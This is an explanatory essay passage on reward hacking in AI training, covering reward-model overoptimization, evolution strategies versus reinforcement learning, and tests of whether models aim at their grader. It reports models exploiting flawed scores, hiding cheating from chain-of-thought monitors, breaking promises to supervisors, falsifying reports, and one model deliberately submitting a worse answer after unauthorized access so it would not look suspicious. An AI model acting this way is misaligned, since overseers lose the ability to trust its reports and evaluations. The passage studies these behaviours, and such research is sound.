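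Evolution is an example of this, since people and a hypothetical race of fitness-maximizers might have left equally many descendants under ancient conditions. The example is useful because it shows that the problem has occurred at least once outside a toy model, but we can't infer from it which of two equally good solutions gradient descent will find.

Pope's side can grant the abstract argument and still expect good results, because the network's design, its starting parameters and the order of its data make some low-loss models easier for gradient descent to reach than others. If counting windows is harder for the network than reading the area, training may nearly always produce the first model. Researchers can test this by training many networks and trying them on flats with too many windows.

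## What AI training shows about exploited graders

Developers can repeat a training run, change one thing and inspect the result, which nobody can do with human evolution. Such experiments can test both sides of the dispute over graders. Rohin Shah's position implies that training will find flaws in a fixed score, and Alex Turner's implies that the trained model need not aim at the score.

### Pushing up a learned reward

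A reward model learns from a limited sample of people's choices between replies, so it misjudges some replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimize for a reward model's score. Having people judge all the replies would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its choices on 100,000 pairs of replies to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's replies for a proxy's score and checked with the gold model whether the replies had improved.

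They did this in two ways, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so no parameters change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a reply about a tornado. The proxy scored that reply almost four times as high as the sponge reply, but the gold model scored it much lower than the sponge reply.

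Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues related it to how far the replies had moved from those of the original model. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows

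best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly replies improve at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull them back. Both depend on the proxy and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, best-of-n gives these results:

| Replies to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
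| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best choice is about 147 replies. Beyond that, the proxy's own score keeps rising while the replies get worse. For reinforcement learning, let α be 0.6 and β 0.2. The gold score is then 0.60 at a distance of 1, 1.29 at 4 and 1.47 at 8, but only 0.73 at 16, and it turns negative just past 20. (The second formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

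The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but would never drop, just as the pigs kept gaining meat when meat and fat varied independently. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers when the extra length no longer helps.

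These curves are strong evidence for Shah's expectation. Best-of-n selects without gradient descent, yet it exploits the proxy in much the same way as reinforcement learning, so the problem is the score, not one kind of search. The curves also show that the early gains are real, which is why developers use reward models anyway.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the more capable one did not exploit the proxy more. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This does not necessarily contradict Turner's claim that clever actors find more ways to fool a grader, because neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

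Improving the proxy helps, and so does replacing it during training. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and training proxies on more comparisons gave better results. Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of replacement, assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. In the example, going a distance of 16 with one proxy gives a gold score of 0.73. Going 8 with one proxy and another 8 with a new one trained on fresh comparisons gives 2 × 1.47, or about 2.9.

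Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended these results in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their newer formula, which also accounts for how much preference data the proxy had, explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. The problem remains when developers skip the reward model and train a chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of the replies.

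The exploits can also be more elaborate than long answers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, and including models with nothing to find kept false alarms rare. Changing the score gave them the auditor they wanted, which matched a much larger model on their overall measure.

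### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

If a flawed score is the main problem, a method closer to evolution should exploit it too. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models by evolution strategies, which don't calculate a gradient. In each round, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to all of each copy's parameters. It scores the copies' replies, then moves the original model's parameters towards the noise added to the better copies and away from the noise added to the worse ones.

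They compared this with a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples several replies to each prompt and makes the better ones more probable. The task was to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on how close a reply's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. When the prompt asked for a primary colour, the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

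Reinforcement learning sometimes found this flaw and produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The researchers could prevent it by adding a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Without such a penalty, evolution strategies never produced the symbols:

| Method | Penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
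| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, smaller noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, larger noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The averages leave out the models that exploited the flaw. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards while changing the model less, so they did not avoid the flaw by searching less effectively. On a separate arithmetic puzzle, they raised the same model's accuracy from 31 to 67 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the best reinforcement learning method.

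Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a single token that exploits the grader, while evolution strategies add noise to the parameters once and then always take the model's most probable token. Second, evolution strategies favour parameter settings whose neighbours also score well. Suppose a trick earns 1 at one setting, but only a tenth of the nearby settings produce it and the rest earn nothing. The average there is 0.1, so the search moves towards a region where honest answers earn 0.8 throughout.

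This explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect it describes would protect only against tricks that fail when the parameters change slightly. It would not have stopped Karl Sims's falling creatures, because a slightly shorter tower also falls over. The comparison covers one simple task with four runs per setting, so it doesn't show how often either method would exploit a more realistic reward.

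Still, the result supports Turner's claim about gradient descent that how a search moves matters as well as what it scores. Shah had allowed for this when he mentioned low points in narrow valleys that a search might never reach. The proofs that mutation can follow gradient descent don't conflict with Turner's claim, because they hold only when mutations are very small and the loss is the same.

### Training that acts on the written reasoning

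Developers read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training that puts pressure on this reasoning as well as on the model's answers. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

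During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs are a fair measure of the amount of cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

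In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the training signal, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning, rather than something else about training, therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run.

The reasoning had become part of what training scored, and training exploited this, as Shah would expect. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut scores lower than reasoning that leaves it out, training makes the second kind more common, whether or not the model intends to hide anything. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs changed in a similar way when he began deleting the ones that copied quickly, and they kept copying quickly where his test didn't measure their speed.

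### Several motives, one reward

It is harder to tell whether a trained model aims at its grader, because a model that aims for reward may behave exactly like one with suitable habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats both the aim and the habits as cognitive patterns. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes its definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation within an AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it. The behavioral selection model's main prediction is that an AI will tend to end up with patterns that cause behaviour that gets those patterns selected.

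Turner argues that reward shapes a collection of habits, while others think a capable AI will pursue reward itself. Which of these outcomes training produces depends partly on which patterns the model learns easily and on how varied the training tasks are.

Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of programming task, each with a different flaw in its tests. It could learn a habit that exploits one flaw, or it could learn to work out what each test rewards, which would let it exploit all ten. If it tries the habit in one attempt in 100 and this more general reward-seeking in one in 10,000, training will at first reinforce the habit ten times as often, although the habit works on only a tenth of the tasks. If the model later tries both equally often, training will reinforce reward-seeking more often. More varied graders and more capable models should therefore make reward-seeking more likely, as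 Paul Christiano expected.

In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says the account's most important omission is the effect of reflection. An AI that thinks about its motives might change them in a way that reward didn't select for, much as people sometimes give up a habit after thinking about it.

Biologists' equations can help to track a trait through training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a small model of training with a fixed set of prompts and replies. Each reply corresponds to a type of organism, and its probability to that type's share of the population. A reply's traits never change, so the equation's second term is zero, and

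change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the trait a reply has, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and the flattering ones also happen to be more accurate. If training for accuracy multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Flattery rises from 50 to 55 per cent, although nobody rewarded it. Breeders would recognize this as a correlated response.

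Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for making such measurements in reinforcement learning and identifying which training pressures make a given trait more common. If it works for traits such as reward-seeking, researchers will no longer have to rely only on arguments about which motives training should favour.

### Telling a habit from a wish for reward

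The runner in lane 1 who didn't know the stopwatch was faulty and the one who had checked it had the same recorded times until someone repaired the stopwatch. A similar test for a language model is to change what it believes about the grader. A model that cheats from habit should keep cheating in the same way, while one that wants a good mark should do whatever it now thinks will earn a good mark.

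Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this test at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference, so neither copy could simply imitate an example.

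Stating both parties' preferences mattered because, when the researchers stated only one in early trials, models concluded that the others probably wanted the same thing. So a model that wrote code the grader liked might have been trying to please its users.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its work only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

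| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. It kept doing so when the documents described leadership that demanded honesty but a grader that rewarded finishing the task. It nearly stopped when they described leadership that wanted the task finished but a grader that rewarded honesty. The two versions differed similarly in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

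The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four saved versions of o3, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, the leadership and an invented EU law, while the influence of those three changed little relative to one another. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the others.

To check the method, they trained other models to please a known party. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. It was less successful with the model trained to please users, which still seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model had leaned that way before this training, so the method may have detected a real preference that the training failed to remove.

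These results are the strongest evidence here against the hope that ordinary reinforcement learning will reliably produce models that ignore the grader. They also support Christiano's worry about capable models, about which human evolution can provide little evidence. They don't refute Turner's claim that training need not produce reward-seekers, because they come from one run of one family of models, in which nobody was trying to prevent reward-seeking.

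The test also doesn't show that a model wants reward for its own sake, because the model might be pleasing the grader to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking, and the two would look the same as long as the grader was present.

### Whether cheating leads to reward-seeking

A model can learn to cheat without learning to care about its grader. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated on the tests. They measured how much each model's style of writing code followed the grader's supposed preference, before and after the training that taught it to cheat:

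| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The style had nothing to do with the cheating, and the documents never mentioned it. A model with only a narrow habit of cheating should therefore have shown no change. The first model seems to have acquired a more general interest in what graders reward. The second also cheated but changed far less, so a model can habitually cheat without much of that general interest. Redwood's impression was that the first model had also done more explicit reasoning about reward. The documents may explain part of the difference, because they concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company.

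Højmark and colleagues summarize Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) as showing that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave badly in situations unlike those it trained on. Their explanation is that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Another possibility is that the model learns to act like something that breaks rules. A partial remedy called inoculation prompting fits both explanations. Developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, which brings what they ask for closer to what they reward. But this too can have undesirable effects on behaviour elsewhere.

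Neither Turner nor Shah predicted this spread in their exchange. Shah expected training to reward a mistaken behaviour, and Turner expected reward to strengthen whatever computation had produced it. Both would have to add that a model may use that computation for much more than the rewarded task. As far as anyone knows, nothing similar happened to Muir's quail or the dairy cows, perhaps because they had no general idea of rules or graders for selection to strengthen.

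### Signs of reward-seeking in newer models

o3 is an older model, but Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from several that appeared in 2026. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about what a grader would probably check, and adjusted its answers to suit. Claude Mythos deliberately submitted a worse answer than it could have given, after getting access to the correct ones without permission, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

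Google's figures suggest that a model's written reasoning can leave out what it is doing, so researchers have also looked at the numbers inside the networks. In about 5 per cent of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to earn reward.

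Such reasoning occurs in models from more than one company, but these cases don't show how common it is. The transcripts are often chosen because they are striking. The two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts on tasks designed to bring this out. A model may also think about graders in programming tasks but hardly at all in ordinary conversation, for which it was trained differently.

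### Why correcting the grader may not be enough

When a model learns a habit that exploits a flawed score, developers can fix the score and train again. The habit then no longer raises the score, and training weakens it. Dairy breeders dealt with falling fertility in roughly the same way, by changing the formula they used to select cows, and the cows didn't try to get around the change.

Suppose developers correct every flaw in their training tasks. A reward-seeker that understands the new score will change its behaviour to do what the developers want. It will then get the same full marks as a model that does the right thing for the right reason, so gradient descent will not favour either one. The two would behave differently only where the reward-seeker thought that no grader was watching or that the grader was mistaken.

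Testing has the same weakness. Højmark and colleagues also stated the grader's preference in the prompt, and some models recognized that they were being tested. One said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its developers would have wanted the same answer, so only its stated reason showed that it was trying to satisfy the graders.
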